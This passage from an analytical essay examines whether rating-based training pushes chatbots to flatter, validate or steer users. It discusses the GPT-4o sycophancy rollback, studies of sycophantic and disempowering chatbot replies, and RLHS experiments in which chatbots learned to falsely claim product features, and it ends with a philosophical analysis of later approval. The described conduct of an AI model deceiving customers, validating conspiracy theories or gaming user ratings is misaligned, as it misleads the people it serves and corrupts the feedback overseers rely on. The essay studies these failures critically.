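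Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But their experiments involved no real users, and the work is now almost two years old. It shows what this kind of training can do to small models, but not how often current chatbots behave this way. It also provides little evidence about slow, long-term steering, because the main experiments lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried episodes of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

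### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder example, involving real users, is the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

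The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

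User approval also affected the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would therefore not have been enough to remove the pressure to please users, because a company that trains several versions on other signals and releases whichever one users like best is still selecting for approval.

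The episode shows that real users' ratings can favour a model that its developer soon withdraws. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because several things changed at once and OpenAI's explanation is its own early judgement. It also doesn't show that anybody's preferences changed, since the full release lasted only a few days and the simplest explanation of the good ratings is that people enjoyed the answers, as Erin does.

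OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery or see through it. But Alice's assistant was also trained for her future satisfaction, and it learned to soothe her.

### What people think of an AI that takes their side

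Experiments with people can show whether an agreeable chatbot changes its users as well as pleasing them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these users to be in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51% of cases.

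Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with two of the experiments, describes the two chatbots used in the live conversations. Both were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

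| Supportive reply compared with critical reply | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

For the real conflicts, these percentages correspond to 1.04 and 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. People also rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. After the first imagined dispute and the real one, they were 13% more inclined to use the supportive AI again. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought less of the reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

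So the replies that change how people judge their own conduct also get better ratings, which fits Frank's case. But the experiments don't show that the changed judgement causes the better rating. People may just prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people who became less sure of themselves after criticism and disliked the critical chatbot.

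A further experiment could separate the two explanations. After the first conversation, everyone would read and rate the same balanced reply from a different source. If people who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated this reply lower than people who had talked to nobody, the conversation would seem to have changed how they judge replies. A chatbot that changes users' standards in this way gains an advantage over more candid competitors, even with users who first wanted candour.

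### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call an interaction disempowering if it moves a user towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for these effects. They used a language model to classify the conversations, and on a test set, more than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

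Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, with distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a probable lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

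Sharma and colleagues examined ratings from conversations where users had chosen to give feedback. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs up more often than the baseline. This evidence comes from real users, but it is only a correlation. People who bring personal troubles to a chatbot may rate it generously whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some people may have a robust desire to defer to someone else's judgement, in which case the chatbot would be giving them what they already wanted.

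Replacing users' ratings with a reward model may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Any of them who pressed thumbs up when the draft appeared did so before they felt this regret. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and then acted on those theories. These users may have less reason to revise a good rating, because they now believe the chatbot was right.

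Pleasing users in these conversations can end up changing them. Claude distorted beliefs mostly by validating what users already suspected, and less often by inventing things. Users typically asked for this validation and built on it, and in most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Someone who suspects a colleague may at first be glad of the support. After thirty confirmations they may be certain of a plot, and are then likely to approve of the next confirmation and reject any doubt.

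About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That is a smaller share than the 2% in the simulations, and vulnerable users do not necessarily reward harmful answers. But people in crisis often reveal it in what they write, which gives a model the kind of cue it would need to target them.

### How well chatbots can change minds

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can gain from changing those users only if it is able to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human persuaders, who included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This held even when the experts chose their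 own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

The experts then got a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. They still lost, and matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information more quickly.

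These results weaken the case for dismissing steering because people's minds are too hard to change. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a slanted selection of videos had no detectable polarising effect on political attitudes. But a chatbot has an advantage over such a feed because it can respond to what the person has just written.

But the AI systems in these contests were asked to persuade people, whereas training on ratings rewards persuasion only if the persuaded person then rates the chatbot more highly. Winning an argument about tax policy might annoy the user and earn a thumbs down. Agreeing with the user is often an easier way to get a good rating, which may be why the evidence from deployed chatbots is mostly about validation. Persuasion does more to raise ratings when it changes the user's opinion of the chatbot's own advice.

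## Asking for the rating after the consequences are known

Someone who rates advice as soon as they read it has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. The Claude users who regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted felt that regret only afterwards. One remedy is to ask for the rating once the person knows the result. This is the strongest practical argument for scoring an agent by later judgements, and it has experimental support.

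### Shopping advice, rated before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tested this remedy on chatbots that advise customers. In the main task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may also want the cheapest one that has it. The shop offers three options, and its chatbot can see eight features of each, but the customer has to ask about them. Two similar tasks involve choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

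The training compares pairs of conversations:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. With immediate feedback, the customer now says which shop gave the better service.
3. With hindsight feedback, a "world model" first simulates the outcome, for instance whether the television really has 8K resolution. The customer then compares the shops with that knowledge.
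4. Training makes the preferred chatbot's answers more likely.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes, and the chatbots were much smaller models. Liang and colleagues also calculated what the advice was worth to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, with a maximum of 1.

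The results below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of comparisons, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has the chatbot keep writing new answers for a reward model to score.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
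| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbots learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. PPO made this worse, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps trying new answers finds more ways to please customers that leave them worse off. Hindsight feedback led to lower satisfaction but better purchases.

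Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people a shopping task with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after making their decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
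| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots were about equally good. The second ratings were much higher for the chatbot whose users made purchases of higher value. This is good evidence that later ratings can reflect bad advice that immediate ratings don't.

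But the study made it easy for later ratings to succeed. The researchers told every buyer the truth, and half the participants finished within five minutes. They also told participants what to want, so the chatbot had little chance to change it. So the study tests whether new facts improve a rating, but not what happens when the adviser has changed the rater's preferences.

### Why simulated outcomes help

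Let $p$ be the customer's preferences, and let $EU(s; p)$ be the benefit they can expect if the true state of the world is $s$. An immediate rating reflects the average of this benefit over what the customer believes after the conversation, $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[EU(s; p)\right]$$

The chatbot can raise this number by changing $b$, for example by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. Hindsight simulation replaces $b$ with the world model's own estimate, $w$:

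$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[EU(s; p)\right]$$

The designer can leave the conversation out of the world model's input when it estimates the facts. The world model may still be wrong about the television, but the chatbot's claims can't bias it in the chatbot's favour. The simulation therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to help. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, PPO training still reached a value of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model.

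Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing more of the outcome helps. They discount each later step by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 and assume that the reward for a step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$. If an evaluator sees the outcome over $N$ steps, their comparison of two policies can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Suppose each step is a day, $\gamma = 0.95$ and daily rewards range from 0 to 1. After 10 days the error could still be as large as 11.4, out of a possible total of 20, but after 100 days it could be at most 0.11. However, the proof uses the same $p$ throughout, so it shows this benefit of waiting only for people whose preferences don't change.

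Waiting also helps only with facts the person learns. In one failure Liang and colleagues report, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback says that only the \$950 model meets the requirement, and the customer buys it. The racks adjust as promised, so the customer has no reason to complain unless they find out about the cheaper model. The researchers call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns only about the product they bought. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything relevant, but real customers rarely get that.

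### A formal case in which final reward does better

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which optimizing final reward leads to a good choice, while optimizing initial reward leads to a bad one. A recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. The user rates clickbait higher at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, and their later ratings fall. The following ratings are invented and assume that the user doesn't regain lost trust.

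| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned user | 2 | −5 |

Three plans for ten items then score as follows.

| Plan | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten news items | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten pieces of clickbait | 80 | −37 | −50 |
| Nine news items, then clickbait | 53 | 53 | 13 |

The best plan for each objective matches the one Carroll and colleagues find in their example. Under initial reward, the best plan is to show clickbait throughout, because the ratings come from someone who hasn't yet been disappointed. Under final reward, it is to show news throughout. Under real-time reward, it is to save one piece of clickbait for the last step, because the user rates it before the disappointment sets in. A delayed rating has a similar weakness, since it misses any harm that appears after the person gives it.

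Final reward does well here because clickbait makes the user harder to please. If clickbait instead made the user like it more, and they afterwards rated each piece at 9, ten pieces would score 90 under final reward and the recommender would choose them.

YouTube has used longer horizons to discourage clickbait, which suggests that the first pattern occurs on real platforms. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender that plans further ahead might also learn to addict its users, which takes longer than getting them to click a misleading headline. Total watch time over several months falls when disappointed users leave, but it also rises when users develop a habit they would rather not have.

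A platform could instead ask users the next day whether a video had been worth their time. Someone who watched for an hour and regretted it could say so, even though their watch time would suggest they enjoyed it. But if the platform used the answers as a reward, the recommender could also improve its score by getting users to expect less from an evening, so the survey would help only if users' standards stayed the same.

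### Two ways to be satisfied with a noisy fridge

Suppose Grace lives in a one-room flat and wants a quiet fridge. An honest chatbot recommends a quiet but expensive one, which she rates 7 both when she buys it and later. Two other chatbots each sell her a cheaper fridge that hums all night.

The first says the fridge is silent, and Grace is delighted with her bargain until she hears the fridge hum. The second tells her about the hum but persuades her that only fussy people mind it. When she hears it, it is as loud as she expected, and she doesn't care. All the ratings below are invented.

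| Sales method | Rating at purchase | Rating a week later | With later facts and original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| False claim that the fridge is silent | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuasion not to mind the noise | 9 | 9 | 2 |

At purchase, Grace rates both sales pitches higher than honest advice. Waiting a week to ask for the rating exposes the false claim, because she still wants a quiet fridge and now knows that she doesn't have one. The wait doesn't change her rating of the persuasion, because she already knew the facts.

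Her rating can be written as $r(b, p)$, where $b$ is what she believes and $p$ is what she wants. Let $b_0$ be her beliefs at purchase, $p_0$ the preferences she came to the shop with, and $b_1$ and $p_1$ her beliefs and preferences a week later. The difference between $r(b_0, p_0)$ and her later rating then has two parts:

$$r(b_1, p_1) - r(b_0, p_0) = \underbrace{r(b_1, p_0) - r(b_0, p_0)}_{\text{new facts}} + \underbrace{r(b_1, p_1) - r(b_1, p_0)}_{\text{new preferences}}$$

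For the false claim, the parts are −7 and 0. For persuasion, they are 0 and +7, because Grace would have rated the fridge 2 if she had known about the noise and still cared about it. The case for later judgement relies on the first part, but a delayed rating includes both, and a rating of 9 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Delay can also make the second part larger. Suppose the chatbot that lied stays on Grace's phone as an assistant and tells her every day that a gentle hum is relaxing. Among many customers like her, 20% of those who haven't yet noticed the noise notice it each day, and 3% of those who still care about noise stop caring. Customers who have noticed and still care rate the chatbot at 2, and the rest rate it at 9. If the two changes happen independently, the share of low ratings after $d$ days is

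$$(1 - 0.8^d) \times 0.97^d$$

| When customers give the rating | Average rating of the dishonest chatbot |
|---|---|
| At purchase | 9.0 |
| After 1 day | 7.6 |
| After 7 days | 4.5 |
| After 30 days | 6.2 |
| After 90 days | 8.5 |

The honest chatbot, at 7, gets the higher rating only if customers give their ratings between day 2 and day 41. Before that, too few of them have noticed the noise, and afterwards too many have stopped minding it. A longer delay is therefore not always better, and the best length depends on how quickly the facts become known compared with how quickly the agent can change people.

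A designer can avoid the late rise by ending the agent's contact with the customer at the sale, as in Liang and colleagues' tasks, where the chatbot speaks only before the purchase. This limit wouldn't stop a chatbot from persuading people before they buy, and it isn't possible for a news feed or a companion that people use every day.

The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. After a week with the fridge, Grace may discover that humming has never really bothered her. Her rating rises just as it would if someone had talked her out of caring, even though she has learned a fact about herself. One could compare her with buyers who own the same fridge but never heard the sales pitch. The chatbot probably didn't cause the change if most of them also stop minding the hum within a week, but it probably did if they still complain.

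### Asking someone the agent has not steered

The last column of Grace's table ranks honest advice first. It combines what she learns later with what she originally wanted, but if Grace has been persuaded, she no longer has those original preferences by the time anyone asks her. Another person, or a model playing one, could give the rating instead, using Grace's original preferences and a simulation of how things turned out. In principle, this evaluator would catch both the false claim and the persuasion.

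The evaluator would have to be someone who hasn't heard the sales pitch. In RLHS, the customer who gives the feedback has taken part in the conversation. Knowing the outcome protects them from false claims about the product, but an argument that noise doesn't matter could still persuade them, as it persuaded Grace. The designer could show a separate evaluator only a description of the outcome, but it would have to include what happened to Grace's preferences. An evaluator who reads that she owns a cheap fridge and is happy with it will think she got good advice, unless they also read that she came in wanting a quiet one and a chatbot talked her out of it.

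The evaluator also needs to know what Grace originally wanted. In the experiments, the simulated customer's instructions state the required feature. Real customers often can't describe their preferences that exactly, and people can value the same outcome differently. Liang and colleagues leave user-specific simulations to future work.

If a model plays the evaluator, it has to react to events as a person would. Liang and colleagues tested this in ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 human participants. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But checking a television against a stated requirement is an easy test. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played students with a particular misconception. Feedback aimed at the misconception changed their behaviour little more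 than control feedback did. An evaluator that responds so weakly to the content of new information would be of little use for judging how a person would see things in hindsight.

Whether training with simulated users helps can also depend on the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained with simulated users and an assistant trained to give single replies in real conversations. The best assistant trained with role-playing language models did worse than the one trained without a simulator, but an assistant trained with a different simulator, SFTUSER, did better. The comparison itself used simulated users, so it doesn't settle which assistant people would prefer.

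*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) proposes a way to correct such simulators. A model simulates a conversation that a real user has already had, a judge notes where the simulated user behaves differently from the real one, and another model uses these notes to improve the user's description. This could make a stand-in for Grace more accurate in conversation, but the method can't check how she would judge her fridge a year later unless somebody has recorded how similar customers felt after a year.

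Other recent work takes later consequences into account without asking a person for a later rating. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) simulates the long-term effects of a model's answer and uses them to improve it. In one test, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the original answer missed the risks of a workaround for emissions tests, while the improved one warned of legal and reputational damage. *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) describes an agent that manages supply chains. A second language model scores each decision immediately and again when delayed effects are visible, such as new tariffs making a cheap contract expensive. Both methods aim to correct failures to foresee consequences, but neither deals with an agent that can raise its score by changing what its user wants.

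Even a perfectly informed evaluator would still have some of the problems of initial reward. An evaluator with Derek's original preferences would still approve of pushing him into poetry, and one with Grace's original preferences would still give the humming fridge a 2, even if a year of living with a patient friend had taught Grace not to let small annoyances spoil her evenings.

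## "You'll be glad I did it": the argument from later approval

Grace may later be glad of her year with a patient friend, and people often justify what they do to someone by saying that the person will be glad of it later. Parents say "you'll be glad I did it" about piano lessons, and people say it when they push a reluctant friend into therapy.

### The premises

In the words of the person who acts, the argument is:

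1. If I do this to you, you will later be glad that I did.
2. You will be reasonable in being glad. You will know the relevant facts, and you will not be thinking irrationally.
3. If you will reasonably be glad of something I do to you, that is a good reason for me to do it.
4. So I have a good reason to do it.

In a more cautious version, the third premise is only that you will have no ground for complaint if you will reasonably be glad. The conclusion is then that I may treat you this way.

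In this argument, being glad of an act means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. It isn't a mood, so someone can be glad they had a tooth out while their jaw still hurts.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives two examples that show why the second premise is necessary. In one, a drug would lead her to make choices that seriously harmed her, but would keep her happy with those choices and glad she took the drug. In the other, misleading evidence found on an expedition would convince her she had made an important discovery. The gladness that would follow is not a good reason to take the drug or join the expedition. Alice's satisfaction with her assistant has the same problem if it rests on a false belief about fast food. It is harder to say whether the third premise is true when the later gladness is reasonable.

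### Being reasonably glad of a bad choice

Harman starts with a harmless use of the argument. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. She then applies the same reasoning to other choices:

- Stevie is a deaf baby. His parents can choose a cochlear implant, a surgical device that helps deaf people perceive sound. If they decline it, deafness will shape his character and friendships. They will love the man he becomes, and they won't wish he had become somebody else.
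- A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of conceiving a child. It would make her education and her working life much harder, but she would love the child and be glad that it existed.
- Someone is considering the Army Reserves in peacetime. They like their own habit of challenging authority, but service would make them tougher and more respectful, and they would come to value the change.

Harman thinks the inference fails in all three cases. To find out why, she states a principle that would justify it, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't be in a worse position to judge it then.

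The principle is attractive because some philosophers accept a similar one about beliefs. If I know that tomorrow I will reasonably believe that it rained in Lima, and that I won't be worse informed by then, I may as well believe it today, because my later self is in effect an expert. But Harman points out that this works because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. She denies that reasonable preferences have a fixed aim like this.

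Harman argues that the young mother's gladness is reasonable, so a defender can't save the principle by saying that love has distorted her judgement. The mother may see clearly that it would have been better to wait, and that she would have loved a later child just as much with far less strain, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains the child she has. Her preference is reasonable because she loves that child. When she makes the choice at fourteen, she doesn't yet have a child to love, so she has no such basis for wanting to conceive.

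The example of Stevie is more controversial. Harman believes that deafness limits a person's possibilities in ways that its distinctive benefits don't outweigh, which many deaf people and philosophers of disability reject. To refute Reflection for Desires, she needs only the weaker claim that Stevie's parents aren't required to prefer declining the implant, and a reader who doubts even that can rely on the example of the fourteen-year-old. Harman needs the stronger claim to show that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone concerned. The fourteen-year-old's case doesn't show this, because her actual child would never have existed if she had waited, so waiting would not have been better for that child. Stevie would exist with or without the implant, so if Harman is right about deafness, his parents can reasonably prefer such an outcome.

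She doesn't reject all reasoning from later gladness. If she works on the paper tonight, she will be glad tomorrow because it was the better use of her evening, and that same fact makes it the right choice tonight. She thinks most everyday cases are like this, so expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is right, though other facts can defeat that evidence. Her partial list of such facts includes that the gladness would be unreasonable, or that it would come from misleading evidence, from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

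The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Harman had shown the principle to fail only where love is involved. Harman replies that once the general principle is known to be false, nobody has a reason to believe it about the remaining cases. Her reply goes slightly too far, since a rule with exceptions can still be a good guide elsewhere, and she herself treats gladness as normally good evidence. But anyone who uses the argument now has to explain why their own case isn't an exception.

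The case of Grace's fridge doesn't fit neatly into the list. When the chatbot persuades Grace not to mind the noise, she knows all the facts, her satisfaction doesn't come from love, and she can easily imagine being the fussier person she was before. If something is wrong with her approval, it must be something not on the list.

### Why acting on someone else is different

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) asks what happens to this reasoning when one person decides for another. When Harman thinks about her paper, she wants to know what she should do, all things considered. Someone who says "You'll be glad I did it" is answering the narrower question of whether they may treat a particular person this way. John may be delighted by a surprise party that spoils the dinner his husband had planned, so his gladness doesn't show that his friends should throw the party.

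An act can also be permissible without being the best option. Howard imagines a deaf single mother who concludes that an implant would probably benefit her son most. Doctors advise raising a child with an implant in spoken language, but she has good reasons to raise him in sign language at home. It seems reasonable for her to decline the implant. If his later approval only has to show that declining was permissible, it doesn't have to show that declining was best for him.

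The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of the argument that applies to parents. As Howard reports his view, a parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will one day see that the restriction was wise. Howard sees two attractions in this view. It makes the parent answer to the child's own attitudes instead of to a disputed theory of what is good for children. It also allows that the parent may already know pleasures, such as playing music well, that the child can't yet appreciate.

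Even so, a favourable reaction to the outcome is not enough. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child can be happy about the money and still think the decision was indefensible. Howard therefore asks whether the child will endorse the decision itself.

That is still not enough. She retells a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown of the Fratellini family, who explained on French television why good young clowns had become scarce. His father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and people now disapproved of that sort of thing. Breaking the boy's legs was obviously wrong, even though the son endorses it and the father could have predicted that he would.

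The clown is a counterexample to both the cautious and the stronger versions of the argument. His lack of complaint doesn't show that his father was allowed to break his legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* connects such choices to Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a prospective parent can implant either of two embryos and picks the one with a genetic defect that causes monthly migraines. The resulting person prefers existing to never having existed, so it is hard to say whom the parent has harmed, but the choice still seems wrong. It is similarly hard for an adult to complain about a childhood decision without wishing to be somebody else.

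### Each future approves of itself

Howard thinks the mistake is to consult the person's attitude in only one possible future. Stevie has two possible futures, which compare as follows by his own later preferences.

| What his parents choose | The Stevie who grows up without an implant | The Stevie who grows up with one |
|---|---|---|
| No implant | Glad | Prefers the other choice |
| Implant | Prefers the other choice | Glad |

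Whichever choice the parents make about the implant, their son will grow into someone who approves of it. If they ask only whether he will be glad they declined, the answer is yes. They would get the same answer if they asked about choosing the implant, so his later approval favours neither choice.

In the case of the paper and the film, by contrast, Harman will later prefer having worked whether she works or goes to the film. Howard uses this pattern as the basis of a better test, on which an act is justified if the person will reasonably be glad they did it and would reasonably have regretted not doing it.

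| If the act happens | If it doesn't | What the attitudes support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad | Sorry | Acting | Working on the paper |
| Glad | Glad | Neither | Stevie's implant |
| Sorry | Sorry | Neither | Milo, a bored boy in a children's book who dislikes school when he is there and misses it when he isn't |
| Glad, but perhaps only from making the best of it | Glad | Not acting | The clown's legs |

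One choice can still be better than the other when the attitudes support neither. Harman's fourteen-year-old would be glad either way, but that doesn't make it reasonable for her to conceive now. The decision has to rest on something else, such as her education or her readiness to bring up a child.

Harman argues that breaking a tie by asking which choice would make the person gladder can favour the unwise choice. In Harman's example, Mary has four children and can only just manage. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only the mild approval people have for a prudent decision. Howard also avoids this comparison, because the act changes the values the person would use to make it.

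Howard's test has a possible weakness, which Harman had already described. Just as love can make someone reasonably glad of a bad choice, some experience might make a person reasonably wish that a good choice had gone the other way. The person would then favor the wrong choice in both futures. Harman leaves open whether such reasonable aversions exist, and her best attempt at an example doesn't work, because she thinks someone who accepted torture to save their child could not reasonably regret it. The objection is weak without a convincing example, and Howard doesn't think such aversions would be a problem anyway.

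A more practical difficulty is that the person who acts may influence both futures. Suppose a salesman offers Hana a gym membership. If she accepts, a trainer tells her every week how much better she looks, and if she declines, the salesman writes to her every week about what she is missing. She may well end up glad she joined in the first case and sorry she didn't in the second, which is the pattern the test requires. The comparison is useful only if the salesman leaves her alone in the second future.

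This fits the earlier formal examples. Influenced Bob wants conspiracy videos, but natural Bob doesn't regret missing them, so his recommender can't pass Howard's test. The test also rules out the pep talks, which the person rejects in either mood.

### Broken legs and sour grapes

The clown would presumably have been glad to have unbroken legs, so his case seems as evenly balanced as Stevie's. Howard distinguishes the two using an idea from the philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. As Howard explains Elster's view, when a person's options shrink, they unknowingly come to prefer something still within reach. Their contentment then looks just like resignation to a worse situation.

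The clown's father can see this problem even if he loves clowning and is right that it is a fine profession. He plans to take away his son's other options, so he can't tell whether the son's later gladness will come from real love of the work or from an effort to cope. This doubt doesn't apply to the gladness he would expect from a son with healthy legs.

Howard thinks Stevie's mother is in a different position. She can reasonably hold that a deaf child who learns sign language has as wide a range of worthwhile lives ahead of him, even if an unaccommodating society makes some of them harder to reach, so she has little reason to suspect that his gladness will be adaptive. Howard admits that this account is simplified. Much depends on when a hardship becomes a lost option, and almost every serious upbringing rules out some options. For example, a girl who spends her childhood at the piano will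 never be an Olympic gymnast, but people don't dismiss her love of music for that reason.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues ("In Defense of Adaptive Preferences," 2009) that many preferences shaped by what is available are fully rational and worth pursuing. In his view, the person's own appraisal of such a preference distinguishes it from the fox's. This is persuasive about how people should live once their options have narrowed. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love wheelchair racing isn't fooling herself, and it would be insulting to treat her enthusiasm as a symptom.

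But Bruckner's defence applies only after the options have narrowed. While it gives the old clown good reason to go on clowning, it gives his father no reason to break the boy's legs, because at that time the boy has no preference for clowning to respect. The son's later appraisal of his own preference can't vindicate the father either, since the father's act also shaped the standards the son uses to make it.

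### Approval that would have come anyway

John Rawls raised a similar doubt with an example that Howard discusses. A psychiatrist considers giving a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that would replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards she would sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks her endorsement is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may give the treatment. Howard describes the psychiatrist's justification as circular: the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, and she will be glad of it because he gave it to her.

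Her approval is manufactured, since it exists only because the treatment she approves of changed her. But Howard thinks Rawls goes too far if he rejects every approval of this kind. The patient might develop new values over several years and defend them with reasons that don't mention the treatment. Everyone's values have causes, and a pianist approves of her childhood lessons partly because they taught her to hear things in music that she would otherwise have missed.

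Probability theory helps to separate the pianist from the patient. Let $G$ mean that the act was good for the person, by some standard other than their approval, and let $A$ mean that they approve afterwards. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says that

$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(\neg G \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid \neg G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

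The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of approval after a good act with its probability after a bad one. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1, and learning that the person approved doesn't change the probability that the act was good.

In an invented example, an act is equally likely to be good or bad. People who judge it on its merits approve 90% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. The act causes a share $m$ of people to approve regardless of its merits. The probability of approval is then $m + 0.9(1-m)$ for a good act and $m + 0.2(1-m)$ for a bad one.

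| Share who approve regardless ($m$) | Likelihood ratio of approval | Chance the act was good, after one approval | Chance the act was good, after one disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.50 | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.58 | 61% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 52% | 11% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% | Nobody disapproves |

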